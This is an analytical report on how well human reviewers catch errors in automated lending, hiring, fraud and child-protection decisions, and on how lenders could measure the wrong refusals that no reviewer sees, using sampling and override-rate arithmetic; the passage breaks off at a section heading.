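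The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Those who worked without a model favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. Yet neither model influenced individual choices much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model.

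Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That seems right about individual choices, but a weak influence can still add up. Suppose a model lowers the chance that a professional picks the woman in a mixed pair from 53% to 47%. Over 12 such pairs, the professional picks on average 0.7 fewer women, which nobody could notice from their own decisions. Over 10,000 pairs, the same influence means that 600 fewer women get a job or a loan.

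The experiment did not test whether people notice a mistake in a particular case, because no applicant's file contained a wrong fact that a participant could check. Participants also had a financial reason to follow the generic lending model, which classified applicants more accurately than the fair one (92% against 85%, measured without a separate test set). These results are good evidence against relying on reviewers to remove a model's bias, but weak evidence about whether a loan officer would notice that a file counted only half a month's pay.

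The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, who put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model, and complained that they never learned how their decisions had turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Lenders could show reviewers whether approved applicants repaid, but they can't know whether refused applicants would have.

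### The FCA's experiment on explanations

The FCA study *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) included a wrong fact that participants could check. The researchers showed 8,860 UK adults five credit decisions made by a simple algorithm. Participants imagined that they were the applicant, treated the applicant's profile as accurate, and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for correct answers.

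One approval and one refusal were correct. The other three decisions were wrong refusals, each with a different fault:

- *Wrong data.* The algorithm's data included a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile.
- *Too much weight on one factor.* The algorithm refused someone over debt collection accounts, ignoring an income of £180,000 and the fact that the applicant was using only 11% of their available credit.
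- *A relevant factor ignored.* The algorithm took no account of an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four types of explanation. The table gives the share of participants who challenged each wrong refusal.

| Explanation | Wrong data | Too much weight on one factor | Relevant factor ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available data, with sources and averages | 92% | 77% | 51% |
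| Only the factors used, with their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% |
| The factors used, with importance, sources and averages | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% |

Over nine in ten people found the wrong data, whichever explanation they had. Explaining how the algorithm worked made this error slightly easier to find in two of the three versions, but made faults in the algorithm's reasoning considerably harder to find. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the reasoning checked whether the algorithm had followed it, but not whether it made sense. They also suggest that wrong data may be easier to spot when there are fewer items to read. The experiment did not directly test either suggestion.

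People also misjudged their own ability. Those who saw all the available data judged the five decisions more accurately on average than the others, but were less likely to feel confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (72%, compared with 76% to 78%). A lender that asks its reviewers whether a new explanation helps them could therefore choose the worse explanation.

These participants were consumers, so their detection rates do not directly apply to employees. They knew the applicant's details were right, while a loan officer must consider that the applicant could be mistaken or lying. Three of their five decisions were wrong, compared with one in ten in the example queue, so they had more reason to stay alert. They judged five cases rather than 30 a day, and nobody would blame them for a default. But an experienced loan officer should understand better than most consumers why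 an income of £280,000 matters.

The differences between explanations probably carry over better than the rates. Someone who has just read "refuse if there is a recent debt collection account" may check for such an account and look no further. An employee whose job is mostly to apply the lender's rules could be even more likely to do this.

The effect on the example lender could be large. About 6% of participants who saw all the data wrongly challenged the correct refusal, as did about 7% of those who saw the decision rule. If the lender's reviewers matched the first group at finding wrong data, they would rightly overturn 92 refusals and wrongly overturn 54 (6% of 900), for a gain of 92 × 160 − 54 × 80 = £10,400. If every error were instead an ignored factor and reviewers matched the second group, they would rightly overturn 31 and wrongly overturn 63 (7% of 900). The lender would then lose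 £80 before paying for the reviewers' time.

### A faulty score in Allegheny County

The most encouraging evidence comes from a technical fault in a child protection model. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that uses public records about the people involved to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores for some families.

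De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score on the screen with the one the model should have produced. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, which left 11,802. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. If workers had simply followed the score, they would have treated all reports with the same displayed score alike.

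The investigations support the workers' judgment. Among the families they investigated in this range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, but for only 15% of the rest. Workers also seem to have recognised the families at highest risk, since they investigated them at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

The results for overestimated risk are weaker. When the predicted risk that a child would go into care was very high, the system marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. Even so, workers overrode 34% of all marks and 43% of those caused by the fault, so much of their overriding had nothing to do with the fault. Outside the highest range of scores, workers did not clearly correct overestimates. This matters for lending because a wrongly refused applicant is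 someone whose risk the model overestimates.

Several features of this natural experiment favour human review. Workers had information from the call that the model lacked, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the model existed, so they did not depend on it to form a view. The county had designed the score as one consideration among several and expected workers to disagree with it sometimes.

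The workers apparently did not notice the fault itself. The system showed them a score without its inputs, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the problem, or might have discouraged workers from looking at the original records. The workers seem to have corrected many wrong scores by reaching their own conclusion about the family. A reviewer who assesses an application independently can likewise reach the right decision without knowing the model made a mistake.

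The data also have limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not control which families received wrong scores or how the county organised the work, so they could not test which conditions mattered. Most wrong scores were close to the correct ones. The corrected score is only the model's best estimate, and the later findings cover only the families workers chose to investigate.

The fault resembles the half-month of pay in our applicant's file, since both models used a wrong number that another record contradicted. A loan officer who reads the payslips before the recommendation might do as well as Allegheny's workers. But our lender's reviewer has two minutes, starts from a recommendation to refuse, has not spoken to the applicant and may never have assessed a loan without a score. Even a lender with excellent reviewers could lose this advantage as it replaces them with people who have always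 worked with the model.

### Human and automated underwriting of car loans

Research on US car loans compares how well people and software choose loans, which is a separate question from whether people notice a model's errors. An underwriter who chooses worse loans than a model on average could still spot a mistyped income. Another might choose better loans by being cautious in a recession, without finding any mistake.

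The strongest study, *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), reports that algorithmic underwriting at a car lender produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The comparison is credible because the lender assigned applications at random, in a sample of 140,000, according to an earlier version of the paper. Human underwriters and the algorithm had similar results on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did much worse on complex and risky ones. The researchers attribute this to people's limited capacity for complex analysis and to conflicts between the underwriters' interests and the lender's.

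But the software in this study replaced the underwriters, so nobody reviewed its output. Data on profits and defaults also exist only for loans that the lender made, so they don't cover good applicants whom the underwriters or the software refused. The study supports Green's doubt that employees can improve on a model's predictions, but it did not test what happens when a person corrects the income and lets the model recalculate the risk.

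In an unpublished paper, *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) found that human underwriters did better than software after the COVID-19 pandemic began. At the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen, software handled noticeably more applications above certain credit scores. Borrowers just above and just below these cut-offs were otherwise similar, so the comparison is fairly close to a random one. Before the pandemic, their loans performed about equally well under human and automated underwriting. Afterwards, Khoei estimates, loans underwritten by software were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years.

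That estimate is surprisingly large, given that only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within three years. The method partly explains its size. After the pandemic began, crossing a cut-off raised the share of automated loans by only about 5.5 percentage points, so the calculation attributes any jump in defaults to a small group of borrowers. A jump of just 0.8 points would produce an estimate of about 14.5 points (0.8/0.055). A small error in measuring the jump would therefore change the estimate a lot, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

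The difference was smaller in a broader comparison. After the pandemic began, three-year default rates rose 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that also used people. The two groups of lenders may have differed in other ways, though Khoei adjusts for borrowers' incomes and credit scores.

Khoei found that human underwriters made smaller and shorter loans than the software did after the shock. Khoei argues they did so because they knew government relief had temporarily inflated credit scores and that some industries were likely to lay off staff. Models trained on earlier years could not account for this until lenders updated them, and the gap in defaults between human- and software-underwritten loans later narrowed. Review of Finance's *Models behaving badly* describes the same weakness in online lenders that rely only on hard data such as bank statements.

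Khoei's account of referral partly resembles the Allegheny County case. An analyst who receives an application from the system does not see everything behind its recommendation and assesses the application independently. The analyst can telephone the dealer about inconsistent data, or recognise that an old bankruptcy is still lowering the credit score of someone who has recovered. But Khoei measured defaults, not corrections, so the study doesn't show how often analysts did these things.

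### Advice written by a language model

A lender can also ask a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to summarise an application or explain a recommendation. Its summary of our applicant might read: "She earns £1,100 a month and would struggle to afford the repayments." A reviewer could easily think this confirms the 12% estimate. But if the language model took the income from the same faulty field, the summary and the estimate match only because both use the same wrong figure.

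Recent experiments show that advice from a language model can improve people's decisions overall and still lead them to accept some of the model's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

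Physicians who had been right kept their answer against the model's wrong advice 92% of the time when the advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. When the model was right, citations raised the share of mistaken physicians who accepted its correction from 34% to 77%. A lender that adds references to its summaries might see both effects.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result on sources, from an experiment in which 308 people used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. The results may differ because sources help people who check them but make other people trust the answer more. That is only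 a guess, since the experiments had very different participants and questions.

The closest of these experiments to credit is probably *From Text to Trust* (2025). Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, or whether a defendant would reoffend. They saw a recommendation from one AI model and comments on individual facts from a language model. If the recommendation was "above $50,000", a comment might point out that the person's level of education suggested otherwise. An algorithm that chose which comments to show helped people make more accurate decisions and rely on the recommendation more appropriately.

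This suggests that a lender would do better to have a language model look for facts that conflict with the recommendation, such as a payslip that covers only 15 to 31 May, than to have it summarise the case for refusal. But software that can reliably find that problem should correct the income before the scoring model uses it, so that no reviewer needs to notice the mistake.

Showing reviewers how uncertain a model is may also help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which this reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, although it describes the research on explanations as conflicting. Showing uncertainty would not have helped our applicant unless the lender's model had data suggesting that her recorded income might be wrong.

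### When reviewers catch errors, and how to test it

In the studies where people caught errors, they had evidence that contradicted the model and could interpret that evidence without the model's help. Participants in the FCA experiment could compare two versions of the same fact, and Allegheny's workers had the call and the original records. People did worse when they had to question the reasoning they were shown, when the error was a slight bias spread over many decisions, or when wrong advice came with convincing support. This fits the earlier calculation, in which acting on a specific contradiction made money but acting on vague doubts lost money.

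Experience and motivation seem to matter less than one might expect. The Joint Research Centre's participants were professionals with money at stake, and the 46 physicians were experts, but neither group reliably resisted bad advice. Ordinary consumers nearly always found a wrong fact when it was on the screen. None of these studies reproduces the example lender's conditions, where reviewers have two minutes per case and one recommendation in ten is wrong.

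A lender could test those conditions with old applications. It would take some with verified data and an estimate below 10%, and halve the recorded income so that the model recommends refusal. The payslips would stay as they were. In other files, the evidence against refusal could be a fact that the model does not use, such as a severance payment. The lender would mix these files with applications that the model rightly recommends refusing, so that it could also count wrong overrides. It would then randomly assign each file to one of four versions:

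- the documents without any recommendation;
- the documents first, and the recommendation after a provisional decision;
- the recommendation first;
- the recommendation first, with a language model's summary.

The version without a recommendation is essential. If reviewers also miss the halved income in that version, they lack skill or time, and hiding the model's output will not help. If they catch it in that version but miss it when they see the recommendation first, the recommendation is the cause.

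To distinguish reliably between detection rates of 20% and 40%, the lender would need about 80 wrong recommendations in each version. Twenty reviewers could each judge four per version, or 16 across the four versions. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, each reviewer has to judge 160 files, which takes 40 hours at fifteen minutes a file. Repeating this with new files at two minutes each adds just over five hours per reviewer. At £30 an hour, the trial would cost about £27,200 in reviewers' time, which is less than the cost of four months of full review of the referral queue.

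The example lender needs only about two reviewers for that queue, so it would have to run the trial with other lenders or through a supervisor. The files should go into the ordinary queue where possible, since reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful. The lender could judge success against the 61% detection rate at which fifteen-minute reviews pay for themselves, raised to allow for any extra wrong overrides. If reviewers with enough time and the payslips still found only a third of the halved incomes, the lender could no longer blame the two-minute limit for the missed errors.

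## What happens to the cases no reviewer sees?

Even if the example lender runs that trial, redesigns its queue and ends up with reviewers who catch every wrong recommendation, it will still wrongly refuse the 150 applicants whose cases its referral rule never sends to a reviewer.

The reviewers can't notice this because they receive only applications with estimates between 10% and 15%. They could truthfully tell a supervisor that they study every file they get. An auditor who picked fifty reviewed files would find thorough notes and sensible decisions, but would learn nothing about an applicant with an estimate of 17%. A good review team may even leave that applicant worse off, because it lets the lender claim more convincingly that people make its decisions.

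### Customers the referral rule misses

The applicant whose estimate was 17% but should have been 9% is a false negative of the referral rule. The lender cannot distinguish her refusal from the 2,850 automatic refusals that were correct.

The rule can also miss people the lender approves. Suppose a father applies for the same £5,000 and will repay £160 a month for three years. He takes home £1,900 a month, and the lender assumes a household like his spends £1,300. The estimate for him is 7%, so the lender approves him automatically. But he also pays £520 a month for childcare, which the application form has no field for. That leaves him £80 a month towards the £160 repayment, so he is £80 short. He covers the gap with a credit card, and when he finishes repaying the loan he owes £2,880 on the card, plus interest.

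A reviewer who read the borrower's bank statements would have seen the childcare payments. But he repaid every instalment, so by the standard of a model that predicts default, the lender made no error. The right to request a review does not help him much, since few people contest an approval.

In payments, a retired man might transfer £4,000 to what he believes is an investment firm. He uses his own phone and paid a builder a similar sum last month, so the fraud model gives the transfer a low score and the bank sends it at once, without review. An analyst who saw the transfer might have called him first. The EU AI Act's oversight duties do not apply here, because the Act exempts fraud detection.

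A widow might ask her bank's chatbot how to take her husband's name off an account. If the bank's list of vulnerability signals includes "bereaved" but not this request, the chatbot answers her question correctly and ends the conversation without referring her to a person.

| Case | Who is harmed | What the firm's records show | Who might find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicant refused | The applicant, and the lender slightly | A correct refusal | The applicant, if the lender tells her which income it used |
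| Unaffordable loan approved | The borrower | A loan repaid in full | The borrower, and the card company if he falls behind |
| Scam payment let through | The customer, or the bank if it reimburses him | An ordinary payment, until he reports it | The customer, perhaps months later |
| Customer in difficulty left with the chatbot | The customer | A query resolved without staff time | Possibly nobody |

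The bank has the best chance of learning about the scam, because a customer who has lost £4,000 has a strong reason to call. In the other cases, the firm records the failure as a success.

### Green and red candidates in the ICO's recruitment findings

The clearest official account of this pattern comes from hiring. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about their automated recruitment tools between March 2025 and January 2026 (Keystone Law, 2026). The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers using these tools are probably making solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires.

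Most of the employers, however, regarded the tools as decision support, because a hiring manager looks at the scores on a dashboard and chooses who goes through to the next stage. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes what can happen when a tool scores each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked on every one.

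The colour in this example is a recommendation, but it also determines how much attention a candidate gets, so it is an unwritten referral rule. If an employer asked its managers about the people they hired, they would truthfully describe careful human decisions. The ICO wants employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, including the low scorers, or to provide the safeguards for automated decisions.

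German lenders' traffic-light systems, which send yellow cases to an analyst, have the advantage of a written rule, so the lender knows which applicants had no reviewer. The employer in the ICO's example doesn't know, because which cases get a real review depends on the manager's habits and the records show a human click for everyone. A lender that sent all 4,000 of its refusals to staff without hiring more reviewers could end up in the same position, with reviewers studying the cases with estimates of 11% and 12% and clicking through the rest.

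All of this evidence is from hiring and only partly applies to finance. An employer that fills three vacancies with good candidates loses little by overlooking a fourth, but a lender can profit from every good borrower. The ICO also describes what it saw at a small number of employers and does not estimate how many red candidates deserved a second look. It cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely, but the survey came from Zinc, which sells background checks.

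### A bank that limited its own alerts

Money laundering detection is a close parallel in finance. Banks use software to search transactions for suspicious patterns and raise alerts. Investigators examine the alerts and decide whether to send the authorities a suspicious activity report. The alert threshold therefore works as a referral rule, because investigators normally don't examine transactions that raise no alert.

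U.S. Bank's parent company accepted, in an agreement with the US Department of Justice, that the bank had capped the number of anti-money-laundering alerts according to staffing levels and resources from at least 2009 until 2014. The Department of Justice alleged that the bank employed only 32 anti-money-laundering investigators even when it had more than $340 billion in assets. In a December 2009 memo, the officer responsible for this work warned that staff were "stretched dangerously thin".

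The bank had a good idea of what its alerts missed because it ran *below-threshold tests*, in which investigators examined a limited number of transactions that fell outside the alert limits. These tests regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of the transactions, and in some cases as many as 80%, according to the Department of Justice. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 instead of hiring more investigators and lowering its thresholds.

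The missed cases were found later, when the OCC, the bank's supervisor, made the bank search its old transactions. The bank then had to file additional reports. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, determined that the bank had wilfully broken the law and imposed a penalty of $185 million. FinCEN also penalised a bank official and said that regulators and his own subordinates had warned him that capping the alerts was dangerous.

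The number of cases a firm refers may thus depend on how many reviewers it employs rather than how many cases need review. The example lender's 15% limit could have been set this way. If its reviewers can handle 1,000 cases a month, a manager may have chosen the limit that sends them 1,000.

The bank's percentages can't be applied to lending. A bank has to report suspicious transactions, and suspicion is a lower standard than showing that a refusal was wrong. The harm in the bank's case also fell mainly on the public and victims of crime, whereas a wrong refusal harms the customer whose case the rule didn't send for review. Neither the ICO nor the American authorities measured how many people lenders wrongly refuse without review.

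### Why performance data hide these errors

The example lender could wrongly refuse 150 people automatically every month for years and see nothing unusual in its figures. It judges the model mainly by counting defaults among the 6,030 applicants it lends to each month, and it cannot see whether the 3,970 it refuses would have repaid. Its default rate would look no worse if the automatic refusals included 1,000 wrong ones instead of 50. It might even look better, because a lender that refuses more of the people near its cut-off usually has fewer defaults among the rest.

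Reviewers' corrections are another source of evidence, but they come only from the 1,000 referred cases. Reviewers never see a refusal at 17%, so they can't correct it, and every correction falls between 10% and 15%. A manager who plots the corrections against the model's estimates could mistake this pattern for evidence that the referral band is in exactly the right place.

The next model will have the same gap. Suppose the lender retrains its model on the loans it made, including the 30 that reviewers approved against the recommendation. Some of those borrowers had just started a job, and nearly all of them repaid, so the new model may give less weight to a low first payslip. But it learned this from people with few other problems on their records. The lender has always refused applicants who had also missed a phone bill, so the data contain little or nothing about whether they would repay,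 and the new model has to extrapolate. Some lenders might fill the gap by labelling all their old refusals as bad risks, but that would be worse because it would train the new model to copy the old one's decisions.

A credit bureau may be able to show how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but only for those who found another loan, often a smaller or more expensive one.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, studied an Asian micro-lender whose employees decided without AI whether to approve loans averaging about $450. Over 33 months they approved 44% of 311,200 applications, which left about 175,000 with no repayment to observe. In a separate one-month experiment, the lender approved everyone, so the researchers could see how all applicants repaid, including those the staff would normally have refused.

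The researchers used these data to estimate how often staff would approve applicants who would repay their loans. The approval rate for these applicants was 9.7 percentage points higher for women than for men. The researchers attributed the gap partly to a pessimistic first impression of men, which staff revised as they saw how individual borrowers repaid, and partly to a preference for women that persisted regardless of what staff saw. In a simulation without either bias, the gap fell to 2.5 points and the lender's expected profit rose by 6%.

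The researchers also trained machine-learning models on the loans that staff would have approved. The resulting model was more profitable than the staff, but its approval rate was still 7.5 percentage points higher for creditworthy women than for creditworthy men. When the researchers trained it on simulated decisions without the staff's biases, the gap was 5.6 points. Some of the bias therefore seems to have entered the model through the selection of loans it was trained on. The exact figures depend on how well the researchers simulated the staff's decisions, and people who borrow $450 may not resemble people who borrow £5,000. Measuring the gap required lending to people the staff would have refused.

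Approving everyone would be too expensive for the example lender, so it needs cheaper methods. If the 2,850 people it correctly refuses by automated decision have an average default probability of 25%, it would expect to lose 4,000 × 0.25 − 400 = £600 on each, or £1.71 million on one month's applicants.

### Reviewing a random sample of refusals

The simplest method is to have people check some of the automatic refusals. The lender would proceed as follows:

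1. It decides in advance what counts as a wrong refusal, for instance that correct data would have brought the estimate below 10%.
2. A computer draws 300 of the 3,000 automatic refusals at random, so that nobody can pick the easy ones.
3. Experienced reviewers spend fifteen minutes on each file. They see the documents but not the model's estimate.
4. They correct any wrong data, run the model again and count the wrong refusals.

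Suppose a lender has reviewers check 300 of its 3,000 refusals. If this takes 75 hours at £30 an hour, it costs £2,250. If the reviewers find that 15 of the 300 refusals (5%) were wrong, and the same share holds for all 3,000, the lender has made about 150 wrong refusals.

A different 300 would have given a slightly different answer. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If p is the share of wrong refusals in a sample of n cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

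[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.05 and n = 300, the interval is (0.0564 ± 0.0255)/1.0128, or 3.1% to 8.1%. If the lender repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true share.

| Wrong refusals found in 300 | Share | 95% Wilson interval | Implied number among 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0 to 38 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.9% | 10 to 87 |
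| 15 | 5% | 3.1% to 8.1% | 92 to 243 |
| 30 | 10% | 7.1% to 13.9% | 213 to 417 |

Even if a sample of 300 refusals contains no wrong ones, about 1% of all refusals could still be wrong, which would mean some 30 people a month. At that error rate, the lender would have a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of drawing 300 correct refusals. The simpler textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would give 0 ± 0 here, wrongly implying that the sample had ruled out any errors.

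The interval accounts only for chance in which cases are sampled, and assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong refusal they see. The reviewers in the original example caught one error in five. If the lender gave them a sample containing 15 wrong refusals, they would find about three and report an error rate of 1%, with an interval of 0.3% to 2.9%, well below the true rate of 5%. A lender should therefore use its best reviewers for the sample, and ideally have two of them judge each file separately.

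The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests auditing a defined share of decision logs, such as 10%, covering both positive and negative outcomes. Including both is sensible because the father with the childcare costs is among the approvals. A fixed percentage is less sensible because precision depends mainly on the number of cases sampled. A small lender with 300 refusals would check 30, and if 5% of its refusals were wrong, it would have a 21% chance of finding none. A bank with 300,000 refusals would spend £225,000 checking 30,000 of them and get far more precision than it needs.

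The records an auditor checks also matter. A decision log might record an income of £1,100, an estimate of 17% and a refusal, which are all consistent with one another even though the income is wrong. The auditor would find the error only by checking the payslip.

Random sampling works badly for rare errors. If one in 10,000 of the payments a bank lets through is a scam, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of containing one. An analyst would have to examine about 150,000 payments to find 15 scams, and might not recognise a scam without calling the customer. A bank will usually learn more about missed scams from customers' reports, even though some victims never report them.

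### Adding unselected cases to the queue

A lender can also add some cases that would otherwise go unreviewed to its reviewers' ordinary work. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggested this in its March 2025 draft guidance as a way to stop review from becoming routine. A firm would add randomly chosen people to those its algorithm selected for further review, so that reviewers can't blindly trust the selection.

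For the example lender, this could mean adding 100 automatic refusals and 100 automatic approvals to the 1,000 referred cases each month. The extra review would take 50 hours and cost £1,500. With some approvals in the queue, it would also become worthwhile to hide the model's recommendation from the reviewer at first. The lender would have to delay these 200 decisions until the reviewer had finished. The 100 refused applicants would get a real chance of a different outcome, but the other 100 would wait a day for a loan the model had already approved.

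The additional refusals also serve as a small random sample. If reviewers found five wrong ones in a month, the interval would run from 2.2% to 11.2%, too wide to be of much use, but three months of results would match the size of the sample of 300. However, these results come from reviewers doing their ordinary work. If they miss most errors in the referral queue, they'll probably miss most errors in the added cases too, and the lender will underestimate how many refusals are wrong. Reviewers may also recognise an added case if they can see an estimate of 25%, since referred cases never have estimates that high.

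The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024) recommends random samples for fraud detection in particular, where they can be used to monitor discrimination, measure how efficient the selection is, and discover new types of fraud.

Random sampling can also help detect discrimination. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers in each of two districts, and 20 in each commit fraud. Its model flags 100 customers in one district and 20 in the other. If a tenth of the flagged customers in each district are fraudsters, the bank finds ten in the first and two in the second. Fraud then appears five times as common in the first district in the bank's records, and investigators using a model trained on those records would be sent back there. A random sample could show that fraud is equally common in both districts, but it would have to be large, because 300 customers from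 each would include only about six fraudsters.

In fraud work, review also harms the additional customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. They lose some privacy when an analyst reads their transactions, and a payment such as rent may arrive late if the bank holds it during the review.

### Testing just beyond the threshold

When errors cluster near the limit, the below-threshold tests that U.S. Bank abandoned find more errors per review than random sampling. The example lender could review 100 automatic refusals with estimates between 15% and 17%, at a cost of £750. Among the referred cases, one recommendation in ten is wrong. If reviewers also found ten wrong refusals among these 100, the model would be wrong about as often just above the 15% limit as in the referred cases, and the lender would have good reason to raise the limit.

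Suppose 400 refusals a month fall in that range. Reviewing them all costs £3,000. If 40 are wrong and each correction brings in the £160 assumed earlier, reviewers have to correct 19 of the 40 to cover the cost, or slightly more if they also approve some people wrongly. That is much better value than reviewing all 3,000 automatic refusals.

A bank can use the same method for payments by calling the customers who made a few hundred transfers that scored just below the alert threshold. It would probably find far more scams per call than if it chose transfers at random.

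Testing cases near the limit misses errors further from it. An applicant whose recorded income is missing a zero might have an estimate of 40%, so testing between 15% and 17% would not find her. The lender also can't assume that the share of errors is the same elsewhere as it is near the limit. For the same reason, U.S. Bank's tests could not show what share of all its unexamined transactions it should have reported.

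### Lending to some of the people the model would refuse

Each of these methods relies on someone looking at documents, so it finds only errors that documents can reveal. But a model may be wrong about people whose data are correct. If it rates everyone who recently moved to the country as risky when most of them would repay, a reviewer will find nothing wrong in their files. The lender can discover the mistake only by lending to some of them.

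The micro-lender approved everyone, but this lender would not have to. Suppose 600 applicants a month have estimates between 15% and 19%, with an average of 17%, and can afford the repayments. The lender approves one in ten of them at random for five months, making 300 loans. If the model is right, the lender can expect to lose 4,000 × 0.17 − 400 = £280 on each loan, or £84,000 in total.

In that case about 51 borrowers default, and the interval for the true default rate is 13.2% to 21.7%. The whole interval lies above the 10% break-even point, so the lender was right, on average, to refuse such people. If only 27 default, the rate is 9%, with an interval of 6.3% to 12.8%. The lender has made a small profit and has good evidence that its model overestimates the risk of this group, although it can't yet be sure that lending to all of them would be profitable.

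Such a test costs far more than a review, and the lender has to wait up to three years for the results. By then it may be using a different model, and the economy may have changed. If the model is right, the test also leaves 51 borrowers with a default on their record from loans the lender expected to go badly. Smaller loans would reduce the harm and the expense, but someone who can repay £500 may not be able to repay £5,000. I think such a test is defensible only if the lender checks affordability more carefully than usual and is lenient with borrowers who fall behind.

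The result is also an average. A group that defaults at 17% could consist entirely of people with a 17% risk, or it could be split evenly between people with a 9% risk and people with a 25% risk. The wrong refusals would all be in the 9% half, and the lender could not detect them from the default rate. A lender that suspects both wrong data and a faulty model needs to review files as well as make test loans.

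### The customers outside the sample

If the lender draws its sample of 300 before the refusals take effect, 15 wrongly refused applicants get the loans they should have had. Another 135 were not in the sample and are still refused. The lender now has a fairly good estimate of their number, but this does not help them. They are no better off legally either, because under the ICO's draft guidance, decisions left out of spot checks remain solely automated.

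A larger sample helps only in proportion to its size. To reach every automatically refused applicant, the lender would have to stop sampling and review all 3,000, at a cost of £22,500 a month.

Knowing the reason for each error can help people outside the sample. Suppose four of the 15 wrong refusals happened because the payslip covered only part of a month. The lender can search all 3,000 automatic refusals for applicants whose job began during the period their payslip covers, correct their income and run the model again. Based on the sample, this would find about 40 wrong refusals, including the four already known. A permanent check of this kind, run before the model scores each application, would protect future applicants from the same error.

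Nothing forces a lender to take this step. U.S. Bank stopped testing after its tests gave it good evidence that it was missing suspicious transactions. A lender could do the same, because once it has measured its wrong refusals it can no longer claim not to know about them, and correcting them costs money.

Even a conscientious lender would miss about 100 of the original 150 applicants. The errors in their files would mostly be one-offs, such as a severance payment entered as no income or a former tenant's debt recorded on the applicant's file, so a search for a common cause would miss them. Unless the lender pays someone to read every refusal, those applicants have to notice the mistake themselves and ask for a review.

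## How can a firm or supervisor tell whether review is real?

The example lender can easily count its 1,000 referred applications and 30 overrides, but not the 80 wrong refusals its reviewers confirmed, because its records don't distinguish them from the 890 correct ones. A supervisor who asks how well review works will therefore mostly get figures on activity, such as how often reviewers disagree with the model and how long they take. Low figures can show that a review did not happen, but the figures can't show that reviewers found the errors, however high they are. To find out whether reviewers catch errors, the lender has to test them on cases where it knows the right answer, or have someone else decide the same cases independently.

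### What the override rate shows

Suppose a share e of the recommendations is wrong. Reviewers correct a share d of the wrong ones (the detection rate) and mistakenly overturn a share f of the right ones. Then

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

In the example queue this is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 10/900 = 3%. Very different teams could report the same figure for 1,000 cases:

| Review team | Wrong recommendations | Rightly overturned | Wrongly overturned | Override rate | Detection rate |
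|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example lender's reviewers | 100 | 20 | 10 | 3% | 20% |
| Perfect reviewers with a better model | 30 | 30 | 0 | 3% | 100% |
| Reviewers who overturn 30 cases at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 3% | 3% |

An auditor who rechecked all 30 overrides would expose the team that picks cases at random, because only about 3 of its overrides would be right. But rechecking overrides does not reveal the errors that reviewers missed. If the example lender's reviewers had made only their 20 correct overrides, the auditor would find nothing wrong, and the same 80 applicants would still have been wrongly denied a loan.

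The override rate becomes more useful once the lender has an independent estimate of how often the model is wrong. Correcting an error requires an override, so the share of errors that reviewers catch can't exceed the override rate divided by the model's error rate. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, an override rate of 3% means that reviewers catch at most 30% of the errors. An override rate far below the model's error rate therefore proves that review is failing.

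### How reviewers could meet a target

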